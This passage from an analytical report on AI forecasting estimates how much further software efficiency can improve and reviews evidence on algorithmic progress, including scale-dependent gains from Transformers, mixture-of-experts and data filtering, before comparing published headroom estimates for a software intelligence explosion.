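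A ceiling of 88 doublings is about 26 OOMs of copies, so the paper's "11 OOMs" is not a limit on how many copies the improved software would be worth. Entering 11 OOMs of copies directly would set the ceiling at 37 doublings, less than half as high. The conversion also raises the figure slightly because it counts each OOM as 4 doublings, which is a factor of 16 rather than 10. The 11 OOMs therefore become 44 doublings of effective compute, or 13 OOMs.

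### Years of progress

Headroom is easier to imagine in years, since people remember how much AI has improved over the past few. Davidson and Houlden use a rate of one OOM per year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the same figure for growth in effective compute and calls it conservative. Greenblatt uses 15 times per year, or 1.2 OOMs, at which 11 OOMs would take about 9 years.

All these rates include progress from larger investments and better chips as well as from software. A "year" of headroom is therefore a year of progress from all three, which is more than software contributes in a year. If software supplies half of overall progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software alone would need 22 years at its recent pace to produce 11 years of overall progress.

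The capability gained in a year also varies. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Eleven years would be 154 points at the faster rate and 66 at the slower one. At 15 points per OOM, 14 points a year fits the usual tenfold annual growth in effective compute, while 6 points a year would be only 2.5-fold growth. Cotra and Denain found an even larger speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

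Greenblatt also converts years of progress into capability without going through compute. Suppose AI takes two years to advance from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of perhaps 3 SDs. Five more years at that pace would add 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs. The calculation has to adjust for any speedup AI was already giving research during the advance. If the advance took one year at three times the normal pace, it was equivalent to three years of normal progress, and five more years of normal progress would add only 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs.

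### Leaving capability in its own units

A forecaster could skip the conversion and state how capable the best software would be with a given amount of compute. This avoids extending the reference software's curve to 10³⁹ FLOP, and it still works if that curve levels off. It is also closer to what most readers want to know, since "6 SDs better than the best human researcher" describes how capable a system is and "11 OOMs" does not.

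Capability has no natural unit that covers the whole range. Epoch AI built its index because individual tests usually stop being informative within one to three years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Combining tests extends the scale, but the size of a point then depends on the statistical model that joins them, and ten points near the top may not be the same improvement as ten near the bottom. Elo ratings have a clear meaning in Go or chess, because the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other, but they don't apply to work that has no opponent.

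Forecasters can add OOMs and compare them with past growth in compute, but converting capability gains into OOMs can hide how uncertain the original measurement was. Ho and colleagues compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found that capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year on their scale, with estimates from 0.1 to 1.6. At their central rate of 0.39 units per OOM, the median is about 1 OOM a year and the range is 0.3 to 4. The rate is also uncertain, so the true range is wider. Publishing both the gain in units and the rate would let others redo the conversion when a better estimate of the rate appears.

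## What records of past progress measure

The figure of 0.4 units of capability a year comes from comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. Nearly all other estimates of past software progress track the falling amount of compute needed to match an old result, so they measure progress at a fixed capability. Forecasters then use those estimates to judge how much more capable AI could become on a fixed amount of compute.

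### Matching AlexNet

OpenAI published an influential early estimate in 2020. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet. OpenAI's researchers measured how much compute later models, mostly in open-source versions, each needed to reach the same score.

| Model | Year | Training compute to match AlexNet (FLOP) | Reduction |
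|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 44 times |

A 44-fold reduction over seven years is 1.6 OOMs, which OpenAI describes as a halving every 16 months. The count is in FLOP, so it leaves out better chips, which would have cut the cost about 11-fold over the same period if they had followed Moore's Law. OpenAI found faster progress over shorter periods on other tasks, again holding an old result fixed. Matching a 2014 translation system took 61 times less compute three years later, and matching the Go program AlphaGo Zero took 8 times less after one year.

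More accurate classifiers existed when these models set their records. Engineers designed MobileNet and ShuffleNet for phones, and EfficientNet-B0 is the smallest of its family. The next size up, EfficientNet-B1, reached 92.9% accuracy with less compute than AlexNet had used. So by 2019, AlexNet's compute was enough to reach at least 92.9% instead of 79.1%. Converting this gain at fixed compute into OOMs requires knowing how much compute AlexNet's design would need to reach 92.9%. OpenAI didn't measure this, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

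OpenAI's researchers believed that AlexNet itself represented a lot of progress, but warned that their method could not measure it, because the method tracks a capability only after it exists. The breakthrough that first made a capability possible may have reduced the compute required from "totally infeasible" to "merely high". The researchers thought that new capabilities generally account for more of the field's conceptual progress than later reductions in compute do.

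### Language models since 2012

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate behind the usual claim that software improves about threefold a year. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and prediction error on standard collections of text. Few of these models had the same error, so the researchers couldn't simply compare the compute of matching pairs. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the passage of time makes every parameter and every piece of data worth more:

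*N*_eff = *N* e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, *Y* is the year and *Y*₀ is a reference year. The constants *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of progress. Since training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

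The researchers also checked this result with a method close to the fixed-compute measure. They calculated how much doubling the compute budget would lower the error, and found that better software would take 8.6 months to lower it by the same amount. The close agreement is weak evidence that progress is equally fast in the two directions, because the formula assumes the same multipliers on *N* and *D* for small and large models, which makes the scaling curves nearly parallel. Versions of the formula with exponents that changed over time fitted the data about as well, so the data don't show whether the assumption is right.

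Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, or 4.3 OOMs. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000 times. They say their work offers no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform as well as much larger ones. The largest gain that Davidson and Houlden cite from Epoch AI's data is 2 OOMs over three years at the level of GPT-2. This is faster than the average trend, which would give about 1.3 OOMs in three years, but less than half of the extrapolated 4.3 OOMs.

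### Newer and faster estimates

More recent estimates are higher and less certain. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviews the literature and guesses that the compute needed for a given capability now falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, his estimate includes training after pretraining.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the method. One approach is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them, but there are often only a few such models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a monthly trend gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, per year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Ho assumes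 in his own work that all companies have equally good software at any given time, and he accepts that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to 9 times slower.

Ho also finds it hard to reconcile his guess with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year implies about a millionfold difference in efficiency. He thinks better data explains much of the difference, along with a few innovations whose gains grow with the size of the training run.

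The highest of the prominent estimates is for catch-up progress. MIRI's Aaron Scher grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Intelligence Index, a combination of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each score, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows compute falling by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted towards the score levels he trusted most gives a factor of about 60 (1.76 orders of magnitude). Taking other evidence into account, he expected compute to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

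One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software. If the first model to reach a score is inefficient, later models will seem to show rapid progress even if they only match what better developers could already do. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44 times a year, but the median stayed at 16. Several score levels that never included either model also gave rates of 16 to 26 times a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the average had fallen a lot considering that only two models were removed.

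Other parts of the objection still hold. The rates for individual score levels ranged from barely above 1 to more than 19,000 times a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and newer models are more likely to reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to running them. Scher regards reasoning training as real software progress, though he grants that models are hard to compare when they need very different amounts of compute to run. He also points out that the data leave out proprietary models whose compute is unknown. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case Grok 3 would not belong on the line.

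Scher and the critic ended up expecting similar progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The critic predicted that a year later, some model would score 65 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 13 times less compute. Scher also thought this was quite likely.

Rates like these can't continue for long at one capability level. At 60 times a year, the compute needed to reach DeepSeek's score would fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 10¹² FLOP in about seven years, which is about the compute for one forward pass of GPT-4. So fast catch-up is evidence that the first models to reach a level leave a lot of room for savings, but it doesn't show that this room is large compared with a forecast of 10 or more OOMs.

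### Finnveden's objection and Davidson's answer

Davidson and Houlden cited the GPT-2 record as a reason to doubt the top of their own range. Finnveden asked whether that record referred to GPT-2-level performance. If so, he wrote, it was an example of downward progress, while the forecast was about upward progress. He, Davidson and Houlden all expected less downward progress to be possible than upward. He supposed that upward gains were harder to measure.

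Davidson replied that he had not appreciated this. Epoch AI had looked for gains at fixed levels of capability and had not confidently identified any much above 2 OOMs, but he knew of no data on upward gains. He agreed that this weakened the argument against a high limit.

He also described how someone could collect the missing data. They would first find out how good a model a developer could train today with the compute that went into GPT-2 or GPT-3. They would then extend the scaling curves from when GPT-2 or GPT-3 was new to estimate how much compute an equally good model would have required then. This is the calculation for fixed-compute headroom, with today's software in place of the best possible software.

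The correction removes a reason to doubt the high limit but gives no reason to believe it. The 2 OOMs are what researchers achieved in three years, not a limit on progress in the downward direction. Developers have little commercial reason to keep looking for cheaper ways to train a model as weak as GPT-2.

Computer scientists have already made this kind of comparison for SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any set of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. As Ho and colleagues recount, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so on the old machines, twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, the software gain is about 3 OOMs at fixed compute.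 The comparison is easy because the old solvers still run. By contrast, extending GPT-3's scaling curve would require training much larger models with 2020 methods and data, at great expense and for no practical benefit.

### What GPT-3's compute buys now

The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is a partial version of Davidson's test. The two models used about the same training compute, so the newer one's higher MMLU score is a gain at fixed compute. Ho converts this gain into an equivalent increase in compute, using the relation between MMLU scores and pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. He finds that software efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year, or 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs in total over the five years between the models.

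That is 0.3 to 0.7 OOMs a year, compared with 0.43 for the 8.4-month halving and 0.67 for the GPT-2 record. So this test gives no sign that upward progress has been faster than downward progress, but it has errors in both directions. The later GPT models used in Ho's conversion had better software as well as more compute. With GPT-3's software, each extra OOM of compute would probably have raised scores less, so the conversion is likely to understate the gain. But gpt-oss-20b can reason before it answers, and it may have learned partly from the outputs of larger models. Both would raise its score without showing that OpenAI could get the same improvement in its largest models. MMLU also covers only one kind of skill, and its scores stop at 100%.

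Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a stronger result. Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, trained a model with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute. On private code the model had not seen, its prediction error equalled that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3's methods would almost certainly have needed more compute than DeepSeek's to reach the same error. The gain at fixed compute since 2020 is therefore at least 60 times (1.8 OOMs) on this measure, and could be far higher.

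The 60-fold figure overstates Magic's software lead over DeepSeek, because DeepSeek did not train its model to make the best use of training compute. It used about 675 training tokens for each parameter the model uses at a time, instead of the optimal 20 or so, presumably because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The advantage also varies with the kind of text. By Magic's scaling curves, its methods are 127 times as efficient as DeepSeek's at predicting solutions to mathematics problems but only 21 times as efficient at predicting mathematics papers.

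Magic also trained a model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million. It estimates that matching this model with DeepSeek's methods would cost over $100 million. At equal prices per FLOP, this is a gain of more than 25 times at fixed compute, compared with 48 times at DeepSeek's level of performance on Magic's curve for code. Because the 25-fold gain is a minimum, Magic's advantage could be the same at both levels of performance, as with parallel curves, or larger at the higher level.

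Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a more controlled experiment on a much smaller scale. They took a typical open model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had increased efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold, which multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. When they compared scores directly at 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the contributions of data and models were mostly additive.

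This is close to measuring what GPT-2's compute could achieve today, except that GPT-2 took almost 200 times as much compute as their largest models. They also think the efficiency figure understates the value of improvements in model design, which mainly made larger training runs possible. Older designs often became unstable or ran out of memory as they grew. If GPT-2's recipe would have failed at the scale needed to match a modern model, extending its scaling curve that far assumes results it could never have reached, and makes the progress since then look too small.

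### Fixed results and fixed hardware

In a software intelligence explosion, a company keeps using all of its chips, whereas the last model in the AlexNet record used one forty-fourth of the original compute. So unless the scaling curves are parallel, the record only approximates the company's rate of progress.

Estimates of progress on ImageNet can depend heavily on the method used. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach a single target from 2012 and found that it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a scaling formula to image classifiers and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months. Over seven years, the first rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 40, and the second by a factor of about 650.

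One possible explanation is that software improved faster for larger and more accurate classifiers, which a measure based on 2012 accuracy wouldn't capture. OpenAI's results for the harder target of 92.9% accuracy don't settle this. OpenAI reports a halving time of 17 months, which suggests no such pattern, but the dates and compute figures in its table imply about 12 months. The rest of the difference may come from the statistical method. Either way, using the 16-month figure to estimate progress on fixed hardware could give an error of more than an order of magnitude after seven years.

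Counting in FLOP also leaves out some improvements that matter to a company with a fixed set of chips. Better software can reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data, and can use less precise numbers, which lets the chip perform more operations per second. According to a rough estimate from early 2024, based on multiplying the likely gains from known techniques since GPT-3, OpenAI could train an equally good model with 170 times fewer FLOP and about 410 times less chip time, after adjusting for faster chips. The extra factor of about 2.4 is software progress on fixed hardware that a record in FLOP would not include.

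### What the 2026 loss data hold fixed

The newest record of progress fits neither measure. Pachocki published the prediction errors of 13 OpenAI base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. OpenAI tested them all on the same text, taken from its own code. The company and the test are the same for every model, but capability and training compute both vary.

A lower error can come from more compute, which moves a model along its scaling curve, or from better software, which shifts the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.05. A model with an error 0.1 lower than its predecessor's could have used 100 times as much compute with the same software, or the same compute with software 100 times as efficient. The finding by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham that the error has fallen seven times faster since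 February 2026 is consistent with either explanation.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no acceleration in research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company solved its training problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used compute that it already had. The steep fall since February would then combine larger training runs with software progress from earlier years, and its slope would not be a yearly rate of either.

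Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. He adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect comparisons with the oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small.

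Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a record of pretraining loss misses. Among open reasoning models whose base models have the same prediction error, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise about 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result is similar whether the test text is code, web pages or a mixture. A graph of pretraining loss would therefore miss about half of the recent progress in these models. Part of that half comes from developers using more compute for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason, rather than from better software. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models like OpenAI's.

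## Experiments on gains that grow with scale

To test whether an improvement is worth more in a large training run than in a small one, researchers train an old design and a new one at several sizes and check whether the gap between the two scaling curves changes. If it does, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the capability-relative and absolute measures of headroom give different numbers. Researchers cannot easily learn this from a record of released models, because those models differ in both software and training budget.

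Gundlach and colleagues ran this experiment to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023.

### Small models, old and new

The experiments used three designs, all trained on web text. The first was an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and was a leading design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The second was a modern Transformer. The third, called the Retro Transformer, was the modern one with four later refinements undone, including its way of encoding word order. Each design was trained at eight sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformers and 11.2 million for the LSTM.

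They also ran ablations, removing one refinement at a time from a design and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. No refinement cut the compute needed by a factor of 4 or more, and most cut it by a factor of less than 1.5. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, multiplying the separate gains between the Retro and the modern Transformer predicts a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the actual gain was only 1.3-fold (about 0.1 OOMs instead of 0.5), presumably because several refinements solve the same problem. Davidson and Houlden's seven factors could overlap in the same way.

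At the smallest scale, the modern Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM. Gundlach and his co-authors also included published estimates for improvements they had not tested: 2 times for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains came to only about 60 times, far short of 22,000.

But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The curves for the Retro and modern Transformers stayed almost parallel, as did those for two different optimisers. So of the changes tested by training models, only the switch from LSTMs to Transformers clearly changed the slope.

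Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent change by calculation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and little of it for more data. The Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022, recommending that both grow together. Assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older advice wasted. The waste is negligible around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP the correction improves compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

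To estimate gains at that scale, they fitted straight lines to their results on logarithmic axes and extended the lines. They published revised estimates in November 2026.

| Gain | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 times | 29 times |
| LSTM to Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 725 times | 352 times |
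| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |
| All improvements, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 6,930 times | 3,360 times |

The last row includes a factor of about 2.6 for improvements treated as equally useful at every scale. The figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP was chosen because it fits the trend among notable models in 2023. The largest runs were much bigger. GPT-4 took about 1,600 times as much compute, so if the lines stay straight up to that scale, OpenAI gained far more from the same changes.

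### Whose compute stays fixed

The paper defines the gain at a given amount of compute for the older algorithm, but it reports its main results at a given amount of compute for the newer one. For example, the 6-fold gain means that the LSTM would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match the prediction error that a Transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP.

At large scales, the size of the gain depends heavily on whether the compute budget is assigned to the Transformer or the LSTM. On the curves fitted in the revised version, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the LSTM has that budget instead, a Transformer can match it with about 1/230 as much. The reported gains of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300, which is close to the first figure, so they describe a Transformer with the stated budget.

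For a developer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, moving from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency by about 3.1 OOMs at fixed compute and 2.4 OOMs at fixed capability. Both figures come from extrapolated curves, but they show that the two measures differ for a real improvement, with the first gain 1.3 times the second in OOMs.

### The same history at two budgets

The contrast is larger between compute budgets. The original version of the paper estimated a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400 times (4.3 OOMs) by 2025, at a training compute of around 10²³ FLOP. Forethought reports that the same estimates give only 155 times (2.2 OOMs) from the same set of discoveries if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over the eight years from 2017, the larger gain is equivalent to efficiency doubling about every 7 months, and the smaller to doubling about every 13 months.

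Both numbers are uncertain. The revised version no longer includes the 21,400 figure and lowers the 2023 total by 0.3 OOMs. The paper's discussion also gives a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost an OOM below Forethought's figure.

The gains of 21,400 and 155 are both measured at fixed compute, but for different budgets. Each can also be read as a compute saving for a developer who started with a larger budget. A developer who had used 1.55 × 10²⁰ FLOP on an LSTM could match the result today with 10¹⁸ FLOP, a 155-fold saving. For a 21,400-fold saving, a developer would first have had to use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on an LSTM, which nobody has done. A record of the compute needed to match old results therefore cannot include the larger gain.

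Scale dependence is another possible explanation for the steady progress in such records. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute of leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, so a trend that looks like a stream of discoveries could mostly come from a few discoveries whose gains grew with scale. Byrnes (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* about the trend that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found.

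### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters. Gundlach and colleagues treated the efficiency gain over dense models as a constant factor of 2. Tian, Chen and colleagues found in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) that the gain grows with compute.

A team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models and measured how much compute a dense model needed to match each mixture-of-experts design. At every budget they tested, from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, using a smaller share of the sub-networks at a time gave a lower error, and the advantage over dense models increased with the budget. For a design that uses about 3% of its sub-networks at a time, their fitted formula implies that a dense model needs roughly 3 times as much compute to match it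 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 7 times as much at 10²² FLOP. The gain grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

They then trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 0.85 billion for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, and its training used less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms the predicted size of the gain near 10²² FLOP. The claim that the gain keeps growing beyond that scale is still an extrapolation.

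Other estimates differ in size but not in direction. Forethought cites a paper that reports a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP, where the Ant Group formula gives between 4 and 5. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, which announced Gundlach and colleagues' work, argued that many studies understate the benefit because they don't account for how a mixture-of-experts model should be trained. At equal compute, it should have fewer active parameters than a dense model and train on more text. Replacing the constant factor of 2 with the Ant Group numbers would widen the difference between the gains at 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP by another half an order of magnitude.

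### Filtering data

Some improvements lose value with scale. Developers usually filter out most of the text they collect from the web as low quality, which helps when they have only enough compute to train on a fraction of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied what happens when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

In one experiment, researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of increasing size on each version for longer and longer, repeating the text when it ran out. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six at low compute but the best at high compute. Models with at least 330 million parameters benefited from the unfiltered text once they had trained for long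 enough, but the smallest model, with 15 million, showed no sign that it ever would.

A large model, with 330 million parameters, did better even when the researchers added web pages with randomly shuffled words to its training data, perhaps because a shuffled sentence about France and Paris still shows that the two words are related.

The crossover came later for larger samples. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample before unfiltered text did better than filtered text, and about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. From this trend, Mohri and colleagues project that a full collection of 240 trillion tokens would beat a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra and 100 times what Davidson and Houlden assume for ASARA, so filtering should remain useful for some time.

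In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had found the same reversal in models that learn from captioned images. A popular filter that kept about 10% of the data helped when compute was low, but its advantage shrank as compute grew and became a disadvantage by the time the model had trained on each remaining example about 32 times.

In both studies, filtering stops helping because the good examples run out. A developer who could produce more text of the same quality might keep the benefit, but neither study tested this. Mohri and colleagues also left out synthetic data and all training after pretraining. Still, for this kind of improvement, the gain at fixed compute is smaller than the saving at fixed capability. This matters because Patel and Han attributed more of the recent progress in small models to data than to model design.

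### How far the evidence reaches

The LSTM results are the weakest part of the evidence. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the Transformer runs no more than 10¹⁸, so conclusions about 10²³ rest on about five OOMs of extrapolation. Small differences in slope compound over that range. The revised paper's sensitivity analysis gives a range of 485 to 35,860 times, or 2.7 to 4.6 OOMs.

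The LSTM may also have done worse than it should. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and small choices can matter. Switching off dropout, a standard technique, reduced a small LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes could make its curve steeper and shrink the estimated gain. Still, outside estimates give some support for a gain that grows with scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the Transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 60. Gundlach and colleagues get 91 when they extrapolate to the leading models of 2017. All of these are well above the 6-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the growth with scale is more certain than the exact slope.

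Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or on training after pretraining, which is a larger omission. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, since training has no success to reinforce if the model never solves a problem. Forethought thinks this is likely but knows of no study that measures how reinforcement learning's compute-equivalent gain changes with compute.

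### Byrnes's account

Byrnes agrees that the usual exponential trend is mostly an artefact, but he disputes the idea that efficiency explains most of what has improved. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have raised training efficiency by at most about 10 times since 2018. He attributes the rest of the progress to other changes:

- Techniques that let models handle much longer documents, which he considers very important but cannot quantify.
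- Optimisations for particular chips, which save time and money without reducing the FLOP count. He thinks each setup has a ceiling, because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy.
- Better data, including text written by paid experts and the outputs of larger models.
- Changes such as reasoning, tool use and training on human feedback, which make models more useful in ways that he doesn't think efficiency can express.

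As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a factor of 600. He suggests that this could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from data. The split is a guess, but algorithms and data together give a factor of 40, close to the 44 that Patel and Han measured over six years at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The trend of required compute halving every 8.4 months would have given a factor of about 1,000 in seven years. So at the level of GPT-2, progress since the Transformer arrived looks much slower than the trend.

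*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only 6 of more than 40 innovations. It credits Muon, a newer optimiser, with a gain of about 2x on its own, and describes a gain of more than 10x on a common-sense test without distillation or synthetic data. The ablations are therefore incomplete, but the gains they measured did not multiply, so the number of innovations is a poor guide to their combined effect.

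### More or less headroom at a fixed budget

One argument for lower headroom is that past progress depended on growing compute budgets. If efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, a forecaster who applies the 7-month rate to a company with fixed compute will expect nearly twice as many OOMs of efficiency gains a year as the history supports. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms but gain little from them until the company acquired more chips.

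A company with fixed compute can still benefit from gains that grow with scale if its budget is large. On the original estimates, a company that had 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and never added more would have gained the full 4.3 OOMs by 2025. About 2.9 of them would have come at once, when it replaced its LSTMs with Transformers, and the remaining 1.4 over the rest of the period. For a company that trains ASARA with 10²⁸ FLOP, the pace of progress therefore depends on whether its AI researchers find another change whose gains grow with scale. If they do, the gain at fixed compute will be larger than the fall in compute needed to match old results would suggest. If they find only improvements that give the same gain at every scale, progress will be closer to the slower pace that followed the switch to Transformers.

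Forethought adds a reason to expect more such discoveries at large scale. Each increase in compute lets researchers test algorithms that would have looked useless before, so a company with 10²⁸ FLOP can explore ideas that nobody has yet had enough compute to try. If so, the past rate is a poor guide to the future rate, which could be higher or lower.

Finding algorithms whose gains grow with scale may take a lot of compute. The Transformer's advantage was only about sixfold in the smallest experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms could perform worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A company with fixed compute would have to use a large share of it for each serious test. Some of the best software might then remain undiscovered, which would make the effective limit lower than the theoretical one.

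## Published figures restated on a common basis

Published estimates of how far software can still improve range from less than 2 OOMs to 19. Much of the difference comes from the starting point, since some forecasters count from 2020 software and others from a system nobody has built yet. They also define software differently, and most do not say clearly whether they hold capability or compute fixed.

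The highest figures come from Forethought. In a March 2025 research note, Forethought counted 5 OOMs between a future GPT-6 and human learning and added Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning, for a midpoint of about 12. A companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), uses the same two parts. In August, Davidson and Houlden published the fuller Forethought estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs and a variant of their simulation that starts before ASARA and uses 9 to 19 OOMs.

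Davidson's earlier report, written in 2023 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecasts how quickly AI could go from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating all of it. He estimated that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10³⁶ FLOP, and he treated better software as a reduction in that figure. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast uses its Direct Approach, which extrapolates a scaling law to estimate how much compute an AI needs to write scientific work that a human judge cannot tell from an expert's. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of automation in which users can set their own ceiling on software efficiency. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation that runs from the automation of coding to superintelligence.

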